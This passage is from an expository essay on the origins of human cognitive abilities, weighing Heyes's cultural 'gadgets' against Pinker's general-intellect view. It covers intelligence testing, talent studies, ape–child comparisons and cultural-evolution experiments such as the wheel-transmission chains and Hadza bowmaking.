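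Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, is less impressed by the effects of conversation, because practice with words would be expected to improve performance on verbal tests. There is also evidence that apes, and infants too young to talk, look towards where a person with a false belief is about to search. Heyes suggests that they respond to simpler cues, such as colours, shapes and movements. Morin once supported the infant research, but considers Heyes's doubts stronger now that others have had difficulty repeating one of its best-known results.

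Children in different countries also pass tests of mindreading in different orders. Morin compares this with puberty, whose timing varies with social circumstances although nobody would call it a cultural invention. Heyes answers that culture affects how mindreading develops and in what order, as well as when. The differences in order are modest, however, with typically only two tests in a series of five changing places.

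Heyes emphasises that people seem to learn grammar with a general ability to learn sequences. Computer simulations of sequence learning, with no built-in grammar, handle complex sentences in a human-like way. People appear to use the same process for artificial grammars as for real ones, and adults correct children's mistakes more often than Chomsky assumed. Dominey (2019), in *Language is not a gadget*, accepts that general mechanisms explain much of language learning but thinks Heyes overlooks some of the special properties of language. Heyes is sympathetic, and agrees that language is an unusual gadget because it makes so many others possible.

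Grammar remains the hardest case for Heyes. Gerrans points out that Mandarin-speaking and English-speaking children process ambiguous sentences such as "he said he did not order either pasta or sushi" in the same way. Chomsky's followers conclude that the children share innate knowledge, and Gerrans writes that Heyes needs another explanation. Her general reply is that languages share few if any features beyond those that define a language, but she doubts that evidence can still settle the matter, because the genetic theory has changed so often.

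Gerrans also mentions language models, which learn from text by general statistical methods. They produce complex sentences, and researchers have found patterns inside one model that correspond to grammatical categories. This is good evidence that a general learner could acquire grammar from examples. It does not show that children learn grammar without innate help, because a model trains on far more words than a child hears, and Heyes's test is about what is in the child's surroundings.

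### Twins, genes and speed

Del Giudice (2019), in *Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto*, accuses Heyes of choosing her evidence selectively. One study of two-year-olds found that identical twins were more alike in imitation than fraternal twins, and estimated heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, at 30 per cent. Heyes cited it in her book as finding no such difference between the twins, and left out a second study that estimated heritability at 45 per cent. For mindreading, she relied on a study that found no specific genetic influence, while others had found heritabilities of 15 to 35 per cent.

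Heyes admitted that she had misreported the imitation study. She added that her case rests on experiments rather than twin studies, and that genes may affect imitation indirectly, through attention or motivation. Del Giudice himself gives a reason not to rely on twin studies. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are 40 to 50 per cent heritable, though nobody supposes that people evolved to play chess. And a trait that genes had made identical in everyone would show no heritability. The accusation of selective reporting is fair, but by Del Giudice's own argument the correct figures could not refute Heyes's theory.

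A more difficult objection is that there is an intermediate view between gadgets and instincts. Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, point out that most believers in innate mental structure now think genes only partly specify systems for learning about particular subjects, and that learning completes them. Heyes accepts that a theory of this kind could accommodate all her data, but has more confidence in theories that predict results in advance. That is a good reason to prefer her theory where its predictions have succeeded, as they have for imitation, but a weaker reason to reject the intermediate view of language, where she thinks evidence may no longer be able to settle the question.

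Natural selection might also act on gadgets once they exist. If imitation was useful, genes that made it easier to learn should have spread, until children needed little or no experience. Biologists call this genetic assimilation, a form of genetic accommodation, in which selection adjusts the genes that influence a new trait and may make it more or less dependent on experience. Daniel Dor, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka wanted Heyes to give accommodation a central place. She answers that the known examples concern the bodies of plants and insects, and that without examples from mammal behaviour, anyone could find accommodation wherever they looked. She thinks assimilation is testable, though. For example, it should make learning faster in natural conditions than in unnatural ones, but she has found no good evidence that it does.

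Heyes also has a theoretical reason to expect little genetic assimilation, which is that customs, technologies and ways of talking about the mind change too fast for genes to follow, so children do better with mechanisms that culture can quickly revise. Brown disputes that culture can do this. An archer can change a bow, shoot an arrow and see whether the change helped. A mental mechanism is harder to observe, and so closely tied to the rest of the organism that changing one part may disturb others. She argues that a gadget is more like a forelimb than a bow in these respects, and should evolve about as slowly as a genetic trait. Brown does not regard this as a refutation, since Heyes's main evidence is experimental, but it does weaken Heyes's explanation of why genes have not taken over. Gadgets can at least spread quickly, even if people find them hard to redesign. Reading, for example,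 has reached more than 80 per cent of the world's population in about 6,000 years.

The history of reading raises a different problem for Heyes, who thinks that gadgets evolved through cultural group selection, in which groups with a useful trait gain more members or give rise to more new groups. Morin argues that literacy did not spread in this way. The Egyptian alphabet passed to peoples who had no ties to Egypt, and it kept spreading after Egypt fell. He asks why mindreading should have been different. Heyes doubts that modern history reflects ancient conditions, and says that she has a broader conception of group selection in mind. Morin had anticipated both answers. Anthropologists have good reason to think that early groups mixed and exchanged ideas, and if group selection includes one people copying another, it is no longer a distinctive claim. Morin's argument is stronger, but children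 could still inherit their mental mechanisms through culture even if those mechanisms had spread from person to person, as writing did.

### Are the methods of science gadgets?

Heyes's four main case studies are choosing whom to learn from, imitation, mindreading and language. All four concern learning from other people. They might explain how a student follows a physics lecture, but not how anyone discovered the physics. Replying to Morin, Heyes classes electricity and radioactivity as grist, and grants that deliberate design has played a larger part in grist than in mills. The discoveries of science are therefore not gadgets, though its methods are harder to classify.

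Suppose a pupil wants to know whether seedlings need light. She puts one tray under a lamp and another in the dark, and gives both the same soil, water and warmth. Her finding about seedlings is knowledge. The rule she followed, to change one thing and keep the rest the same, is a technique, which she can state in a sentence and apply like a recipe. It would become a gadget if practice changed how she thinks about new cases, so that when a friend credits herbal tea with curing a cold, she immediately wonders whether the cold would have gone away anyway.

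Proof can be divided in the same way. The first odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove that this always happens, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²,

so the pattern continues for ever. The result is knowledge. The method, called induction, is a technique that students can use with very little understanding. The best candidate for a gadget is an experienced mathematician's ability to notice, in an unfamiliar argument, that a step does not follow.

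Heyes's own use of the term would cover all of this. She counts explicit rules about whom to learn from, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet, as gadgets, and notes that they vary between cultures. Fijians, for instance, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. The rule for a controlled experiment is just as explicit. Heyes also accepts that the mental processes specialised for chess, lace-making and calculating with an abacus are gadgets, though only a minority of people have them. Baggs, Raja and Anderson (2019) would go further and count the abacus itself as part of the mechanism. It would be odd for so broad a definition to exclude experiment and proof, but it would also include almost any practised skill.

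The metaphor of mills and grist also fails here because, as Brown observes, the contents of thought help to build the mechanisms that process them, whereas grain does not help to build a mill. A rule that a student learns as a sentence may, after years of practice, become part of how she thinks. Reading provides a stricter standard for when this has happened. A fluent reader cannot look at a street sign without reading it, and can read any text in a familiar script. To meet that standard, people trained in the method of controlled experiments would have to notice unfair comparisons in unrelated subjects without prompting. Heyes's case studies do not address whether they do.

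Even if scientific methods meet the standard, they probably have a different history from imitation. Heyes attributes imitation to cultural selection partly because nobody designed it or set up courses to teach it, and says she would give design a larger role if such courses existed and worked. People did set out to improve experiment and proof, and universities teach both. The gadget theory may therefore be right about how students acquire scientific ways of thinking, but the people who first devised them had to reason without those methods.

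## The view that a general intellect does the work, and where the views part

Those who credit a general intellect see devising the first proofs and controlled experiments as an extreme case of what everyone does. In their view, people constantly meet problems nobody has taught them to solve, work out what causes what, and act on the result.

### Working things out on the spot

Pinker makes this case for the whole of human prehistory, starting from an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore published in 1987. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences. Plants make poisons, and prey animals run, hide or grow armour. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures over many generations. People can overcome the same defences within a lifetime, by inventing a trap or finding a way to soak the poison out of a root. Hunters can build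 a new trap much faster than deer can evolve a defence against it. Tooby and DeVore called this way of life the cognitive niche.

According to Pinker, people reason with intuitive theories, which are everyday expectations about objects and forces, paths and places, living things, and the beliefs and desires of others. People use these theories to model a situation in their heads, devise a plan "on the fly", try it and adjust it.

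He illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They light material from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which they seal with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for movement and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man pulled down a vine, knotted the end and pushed it along the burrow as far as it would go, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others marked where they heard it, dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

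This was impressive reasoning if the man thought of it on the spot, but he may have learned it from an uncle, and the details about insects and termite nests look very much like inherited knowledge. Pinker himself writes that the hunters had inherited some of their methods and improvised others. Lieutenant Strain's men in Darien had intelligence without local knowledge, whereas the Yanomamö had both, so neither story shows what intelligence contributes on its own. Pinker also cites figures showing that hunter-gatherer men eat more food than they bring home until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32, so hunters evidently need years of learning as well as the ability to reason on the spot.

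Pinker accepts that people learn from each other. Language lets them build on one another's discoveries, and sharing know-how takes little from the teacher, who still has the skill afterwards. But he thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining human mental mechanisms, beyond what people ordinarily call history.

### From paths to variables

Hunting is very different from science, and Pinker concedes that people do not readily reason scientifically. Their intuitive physics, for example, resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Yet some people invented modern physics, and he thinks everyone can learn it.

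Pinker explains this by metaphorical abstraction, in which people apply their ways of thinking about space and force to other subjects. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a light went from green to red. The comparison is useful because some inferences about movement also hold for other changes. A messenger who has gone to Istanbul is there now and was not there before, just as a temperature that has gone from 10 degrees to 20 is 20 now and was not 20 before. Similarly, if Rose forced a door open, it would have stayed shut without her, and the same reasoning applies to anything that causes a change. Pinker argues that someone who can treat the value of a variable as a position, and a cause as a push, has the basic elements of scientific thinking.

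Pinker argues that people do more than repeat metaphors they learned with their language. He cites mistakes that children cannot have copied from their parents, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", and experiments in which reasoning about space interfered with thinking about time and possession. Adults also notice similarities for which their language has no metaphor. A man whose barber won't cut his hair short enough may be reminded of a steak that his wife didn't cook long enough. This is good evidence that people can connect very different subjects by their structure. But if people everywhere can do so, something else must explain why only some societies developed physics.

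### How researchers extract *g*

The correlations among intelligence tests seem to offer more direct evidence. Suppose that a large group takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.48 and with blocks at 0.40, and arithmetic correlates with blocks at 0.30. The simplest model treats each score as a mixture of one common factor, *g*, and something specific to that test. The weight of *g* in a test is the test's loading, λ (lambda). If the model is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings:

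r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃, r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves the square of the loading for vocabulary:

λ₁² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

The loadings are therefore 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for blocks. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 36 and 25 per cent. Their average is about 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that Deary and colleagues report for real tests.

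With only three tests, the model usually fits perfectly whatever the cause of the correlations. A fourth test lets researchers check the model, because r₁₂r₃₄ must then equal r₁₃r₂₄. Real scores tend to break this rule. Two verbal tests, for example, have more in common than *g* alone would predict, so researchers add narrower factors beneath *g*. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) uses mathematical, spatial and verbal ability.

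Godfrey Thomson's alternative explanation can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent, equally important processes, and that vocabulary draws on a random 64 of them, arithmetic on 36 and blocks on 25. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 23 processes. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 36, or 23/48 = 0.48. The other two correlations are 16/40 = 0.40 and 9/30 = 0.30. Analysing these scores would give the same *g* with the same loadings, although no single ability lies behind it. Scores might also correlate because abilities help one another to grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook.

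A statistical factor does not identify a mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce it. A mind with 100 small processes might still solve unfamiliar problems of every kind by combining them in new ways, so it is more informative to ask what high scorers go on to do.

### Mathematically precocious children

In the early 1970s the psychologist Julian Stanley began looking for American children with exceptional mathematical ability. By the age of 13, the children took the SAT, a university entrance test for 17- and 18-year-olds, because tests for their own age would have been too easy to separate the very able from the exceptionally able. Lubinski and Benbow, who followed up these children as part of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, estimate that the top 1 per cent covers over a third of the whole range of ability.

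In one analysis, Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into four bands by their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, even the lowest band had done much better than the general population. The highest band was more likely than the lowest to have earned a doctorate, published research or literary work, secured a patent or reached the top 5 per cent of incomes. They conclude that there is no threshold beyond which extra ability stops mattering.

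They also report on two groups with mathematical or verbal scores in the top 1 in 10,000, one of 320 people from Stanley's study and one of 259 from a similar search at Duke University.

| Achievement | General population | Stanley's study | Duke University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science and technology | 24% | 39% |

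In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers achieve more simply because they stay in education longer. They compared 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score they had achieved by age 13.

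Particular strengths also matter. Of 563 participants who had taken additional spatial tests, 160 had produced a patent or refereed publication by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 per cent. Those with patents had tended to do better on the spatial tests than on the verbal ones, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences showed the opposite pattern. An all-purpose ability alone would not predict these differences.

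The study cannot show how much of the later success was due to ability. According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture the children as well as study them, and Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough educational help improves the chances of an exceptional career. If the highest scorers received more help, their scores will appear to matter more than they did. The talent searches also presumably missed many able children whose schools and parents took no interest, so comparing participants with the general population partly means comparing their families. This is less of a problem for comparisons within the top 1 per cent.

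A more basic limitation is that all the participants could draw on much the same culture. A 12-year-old cannot do well on the SAT without having learned some algebra that other people worked out. The study can therefore show how individuals differ, but not what their shared culture contributed. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that after four decades, members of two of the study's cohorts had secured 681 patents and published 7,572 refereed articles. This supports the claim that some people go much further than others with the culture they inherit, but it does not show that they could have managed without it.

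### Apes and toddlers

Apes raised among people have not learned any science because they cannot take in the culture around them. Those who credit a general intellect think apes lack the reasoning power. But children might also learn more than apes from the same surroundings because they are better at learning from people. If humans are simply more intelligent, small children should be ahead of apes by a similar margin in everything, whereas if the main difference is social, they should pull ahead in social tasks first.

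Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

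| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The absolute figures mean little, because participants could get many of the answers right by guessing. The differences between species are more informative, and are strong evidence against the idea that humans start out ahead of apes by the same margin in everything.

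These results are much weaker evidence about adults. The researchers deliberately chose children whose physical skills were about level with those of chimpanzees, according to a passage from *Science* in Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), so the tie on physical tasks is partly due to the age they chose. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a child who has caught up with them at two and a half still has most of her mental development ahead of her. A powerful general intellect could mature later, as adult strength does.

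Herrmann and colleagues expect the later advantage to come largely from culture, which children can absorb because of their early social skills. They cite research in which young children preferred to orient themselves in space in ways similar to great apes, while older children preferred the ways of their own culture. This shows that culture can alter a way of thinking, but not that it accounts for most of what adults can do and apes cannot.

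Their results are also compatible with Pinker's view. Children outperformed both species of ape on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts. They suggest that this ability evolved for understanding people and only later extended to objects. Even so, it would be a fairly general kind of reasoning.

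### Positions in between

A modest genetic improvement in general learning might be enough if culture multiplied its effects. Heyes's starter kit, which includes faster learning and better self-control, is one such theory. Herrmann and colleagues found some support for the self-control part. Children were better than apes at resisting impulses, and in all three species the individuals who resisted best also did better on the physical tasks.

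Henrich's model of copying shows how large the multiplied effect could be. Suppose that 500 people learn a skill for which α/β is 7. Maintaining the skill takes 616 learners, so the best learner falls short of the previous master by about 0.21β in each generation. If a genetic change made everybody a slightly better learner, reducing α by 5 per cent, the critical number would drop to 434 and skill would rise by about 0.14β per generation instead. After 100 generations, a population with the change would be 35β ahead of one without it, although its typical learner would lose only 0.35β less in copying. Anyone who met only the last generation would greatly overestimate the difference between their brains. The real effect would probably be smaller, because skills in the model get no harder to copy as they improve.

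Henrich and Muthukrishna argue for gene-culture coevolution, which adds feedback from culture to genes, as in their cultural brain hypothesis. Pinker thinks evolutionary theory needs no such addition beyond the familiar point that a species' behaviour changes the conditions in which it evolves. Yet he also believes know-how, language and cooperation evolved together and made one another more valuable. The two theories are closer than this dispute suggests, and differ mainly on whether larger brains were useful for solving problems or for learning other people's solutions.

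Genetics may not settle which view is right. Pinker predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and social life will show signs of natural selection in the human lineage. One of his examples is ASPM, a gene whose mutations can cause an abnormally small brain and lowered intelligence. Finding such genes would be evidence against a theory that attributed everything to culture, but it would fit either view, because selection for learning from others should also have favoured genes for larger and more capable brains.

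Henrich and Muthukrishna also attack the idea that individual reasoning is powerful enough to explain invention, which they call the "myth of the heroic brain". Psychologists have documented many biases in human judgement, and even celebrated thinkers have held very bad ideas. This is a good argument against treating inventors as reliable reasoners, but invention may not require reliability, since someone who is wrong nine times out of ten can still make progress by testing ideas and keeping the one that works.

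### Five questions that divide the views

The views make different predictions on five questions:

1. Can a technique improve without anyone understanding it? If selective copying is enough, people should be able to improve a tool while holding mistaken theories of how it works. If improvement depends on causal reasoning, which experimenters can test directly, it should stall when people misunderstand the tool.
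2. Is abstract thinking learned? An ability that develops in much the same way in everyone should vary little with schooling or from one generation to the next. An ability that people acquire through culture should vary with both.
3. Do notations and diagrams do part of the thinking? If they only record thoughts, a mathematician without them should be slower and more forgetful. If they do more, there should be problems that she can no longer solve at all.
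4. Where do new ideas come from? If they come mainly from combining ideas already in circulation, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time. If they depend on rare individual ability, inventors should stand out in tests of ability, and some discoveries would have come much later without the people who made them.
5. Does scientific training replace untutored intuition? If training builds a mechanism as automatic as reading, physicists should see motion in Newton's terms without effort. If they are redirecting older ways of thinking, as Pinker proposes, the idea of impetus may survive and still influence their answers when they have to hurry.

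## Whether techniques can improve without anyone understanding them

If selective copying can improve tools by itself, as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think, performance should rise over generations even when understanding does not. If Pinker is right about how people invent, performance and understanding should normally rise together, and the people who understand a tool best should improve it most. The dispute is about whether people can improve things they don't understand. Nobody doubts that people can use such things, but improvement is much harder to observe than use.

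### Lost explorers and bitter manioc

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich treat disasters like Lieutenant Strain's in Darien as natural experiments that test how far intelligence goes without local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, and ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the region for centuries on seals, caribou and fish. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and drive dog sledges, and went on to complete the passage.

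Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north and ran short of food at Cooper Creek on their way back in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there made flour from nardoo, a fern. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it and grew steadily weaker, probably because nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 and they had left out steps that limit the harm. Both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

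Franklin's case is the less convincing of the two. His party was far larger than the groups in which the Netsilik usually hunted, and the island probably could not have fed so many people, whatever they knew. Burke and Wills had plenty of nardoo and lacked only the right way to prepare it, which they could hardly have worked out from its taste. As in Darien, the deaths show how hard it is to replace local knowledge quickly, but not whether the Yandruwandha found the method by reasoning or by accident.

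Bitter manioc, a starchy root that releases cyanide, bears more directly on understanding. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre and starch from the juice, boil the juice, and leave the solids for another two days before baking them. Henrich points out that boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but can leave enough cyanide to damage the nerves and thyroid over many years. A cook who left out a step would save hours of work and see no ill effects, so she could reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary, even though she was slowly poisoning her family. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the whole procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

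This explains why it can be wise to follow a recipe even when nobody can give the reasons for it, but it explains less well where the recipe came from. If the harm is too slow for the cook to notice, neighbours deciding whom to copy won't notice it either, so selective copying faces much the same difficulty as individual reasoning. People who eat bitter manioc generally know that it is poisonous, and African communities developed their own soaking and fermenting methods, so they evidently understood part of the problem.

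### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which they could track a technique's improvement and test its users' understanding at every stage. French students, in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the speeds to the next person in the chain.

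The wheel's speed depends on two things. It is easier to set spinning when its weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start when more of the weight is at the top and on the downhill side. The best arrangement is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which closed over 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The average score on this test was 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

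In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a short theory for their successor. Speed rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 were told only that the weights should be close to the axle, 17 were told only where to put the extra weight, 6 were told both, and 18 were told something irrelevant.

A correct theory could still mislead people if it was incomplete. People who had read that the weights belonged near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one would do. In the test they did better than others on questions about compactness and worse on questions about balance. What people inherit affects what they try, which limits the evidence they can learn from. This analysis was exploratory, but the explanation is convincing because the same pattern appeared among people who had inherited no theory but happened to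 build only balanced wheels.

The students did have some idea of where to look, however. There are 12⁴, or 20,736, ways to arrange the weights, and each chain tried only 25. Yet most of the wheels had their centre of mass either in the middle or towards the upper downhill side, where it helps. Derex and his colleagues accept that good intuitions sped up improvement. They showed that a wheel can improve without people gaining a better explicit understanding of it, which is a weaker claim than that it can improve without any understanding.

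### Did the test miss what people knew?

This result gave François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, reason to worry. He and Emanuelle Reynaud were then writing *The elephant in the room* (2020), which argues that research on technology focuses too much on social skills such as teaching and imitation, and neglects technical reasoning. By this they mean the ability to reason, not necessarily in words, about the physical properties of objects and to transfer what one has learned to new situations.

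*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by Osiurak's team, notes that the test offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students might reasonably have assumed it was right about a third of the time. Someone guessing among three answers would average 3.3 out of 10, while someone who realised that one wheel was always faster could average 5 by tossing a coin. The students' average of about 4.5 is between these scores, so it is hard to tell how much they knew.

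Because everyone was given the misleading option, it should not by itself hide a large improvement, though it could hide a small one. The original estimate allowed for a gain of up to a quarter of a point per person in the chain, or a full point by the fifth person.

Osiurak's team built a copy of the wheel and wrote longer tests, with 24 questions, four possible answers and no "no difference" option. This time understanding rose along with speed, as they had predicted, but the result does not show which caused which. Someone who inherits two fast wheels has better examples to learn from, so understanding could rise because the wheels have improved. To find out whether understanding causes improvement, researchers would have to give it to some people and not others. The written theories in the first experiment were a weak attempt at this because so few were complete.

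*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third team's run of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Speeds generally rose, as they had for the other two teams. In all three experiments, performance often dipped slightly when a new person took over, apparently because newcomers tried their own ideas before using what they had inherited. Högberg and colleagues argue that the task records what people do and cannot reveal how they think. That is too sweeping if it includes the tests of understanding, but it is a fair caution about the speeds, because a lucky change and a well-reasoned one can make a wheel equally fast.

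The two camps disagree less than their experiments suggest. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, also from Osiurak's team, describes learning as reconstruction. A learner who sees a bow with a frayed string need not copy the fraying, because she can work out what the string is for. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, agree that people reason in complex ways, but object that learning everything without others' help would take too much time and energy. Derex also co-wrote *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021), which criticises the field for concentrating on social learning. It cites an experiment in which a trick for pulling a string to get food spread to most of a bumblebee colony's foragers, although almost no bee could discover it alone. A trick has to be invented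 before it can be copied. Human inventors work with intention and intelligence, and their variations succeed more often than chance would predict.

### What Hadza bowmakers know

Students who spend 20 minutes with an unfamiliar wheel don't represent craftspeople well. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood therefore interviewed Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania, where over 95 per cent of men own a bow and boys begin making their own as young as three. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2017) found that a Hadza bow transfers about 70 per cent of its stored energy to the arrow, about the same as a modern recurve bow.

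Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes the interviews with 64 skilled bowmakers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. Harris and Wood asked how changing one feature of the bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was about the distance between the resting string and the bow. Increasing this distance generally slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. The researchers compared the answers with engineering and experimental results.

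The bowmakers understood only some of the trade-offs. No group of experts stood out, and older men did not know measurably more than younger ones. If understanding came mainly from long practice, men with 50 years' experience should have had a clear advantage. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than any attempt to improve performance.

The interviews show that people can make and pass on an excellent bow while only partly understanding it. But the interviews were with today's makers, who inherited a finished design, and its inventors may have known more or less about some features. Predicting an outcome in an interview is also different from feeling by hand that one limb of a half-finished bow is too stiff. Harris does not regard the two theories as mutually exclusive, and says that some features of Hadza archery are more likely than others to involve causal knowledge.

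This could explain why other researchers hold that a bow does require understanding. According to *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, its users must grasp that a bent branch stores energy and can propel an arrow. The Hadza surely know this. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* compares the bow with the spear-thrower, which amplifies force by leverage alone, whereas a bow also uses the elasticity of wood. Nobody could turn a spear-thrower into a bow by adjusting its length. Copying and small changes may account well for the refinement of a bow, but much less well for the first use of a springy branch.

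### Knowing what things are for

People who have no theory of mechanics can still use a lot of ordinary knowledge, such as that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind, instead of trying things blindly. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested how much this knowledge matters by preventing some participants from using it. The 1,243 participants played a computer game in which they combined up to three items at a time to make new ones. They started with six items and could discover another 178. Some saw pictures of real things, such as a stone or a branch, while others saw abstract symbols that combined according to the same recipes. They played alone or in groups of six whose members could look at one another's successes.

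Guessing quickly gets harder in this game as the number of items grows. Players can combine up to three items, repeats included, so ten items allow 285 possibilities and twenty allow 1,770. People who saw pictures tried fewer and more promising combinations than people who saw symbols, and their groups discovered more. People who saw symbols and played alone did no better than a program that combined items at random.

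Groups that looked at one another's discoveries more often also gained more from the pictures. Yaman and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. Populations that could both learn from others and generalise from past successes accumulated about twice as many items as populations that could only learn from others. Each successful recipe gave the learners another example of which items go together, and this improved their next guesses.

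The results count against theories in which innovation is merely random variation that people later filter. Yaman and colleagues also infer that human innovation is efficient mainly because of knowledge accumulated through culture, and not because of general intelligence or reasoning. Their experiment cannot support a claim that strong, because people can reason very little about arbitrary symbols, and ten minutes is a short time to learn what dozens of them do. The recipes also largely follow common sense, so knowledge of real objects was bound to help. The researchers acknowledge that this knowledge might have been a handicap in a game with counterintuitive answers, and that their own game is easier to make sense of than many of the problems inventors have faced.

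### Jet engines and vaccines

The wheel suited gradual improvement. Some arrangements failed to roll down the track, but most produced a speed within about half a minute, and a slightly better wheel was slightly faster. A jet engine, by contrast, produces no thrust until its parts are efficient enough for the turbine to drive the compressor with energy left over. Suppose a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 50. If each is 70 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 70 units and the compressor needs 50/0.7, or about 71, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If each is 80 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 80 units and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 for thrust.

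If a builder raised the compressor's efficiency from 60 to 65 per cent while the turbine stayed at 70, the engine would be closer to running but still would not run. Anyone who judged designs only by whether they worked would see no reason to copy the new one. Engineers with a theory of the whole engine can recognise the improvement because they know to measure the compressor separately.

Vaccines have been made both with and without a theory of how they work. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox could protect people against smallpox, about a century before anyone identified a virus. In January 2020, researchers designed vaccines against covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, because they already knew which of its proteins to target and how to alter that protein so that it kept the right shape. They still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people, because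 the theory could not guarantee that they would work.

The experiments on wheels and bows therefore do not show that fields like these could advance without explicit understanding. But they support the narrower conclusion Derex and his colleagues drew for archaeology, that a sophisticated ancient tool does not prove its makers' reasoning was equally sophisticated.

People can inherit explicit understanding as well as techniques. Henrich and Muthukrishna count vaccines and air travel among the achievements of shared knowledge, which they say includes people's standards of evidence, such as whether to trust a dream. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes hypothetical archers who believe that hawk feathers work best because hawks fly fast. Someone later realises that the feather's twisted shape matters, not the hawk's speed, and that a twisted turkey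 feather will work even better. Once the other archers know the reason, they can improve both the explanation and the arrow.

The students with the wheel could also pass on explanations, and gained little from it. But each had only five attempts and 340 characters for an explanation, and nobody had the chance to devise a test between rival theories. Engineers and immunologists inherit theories that have been tested this way for generations.

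## Whether abstract thinking is itself learned: the rise in test scores and the effect of schooling

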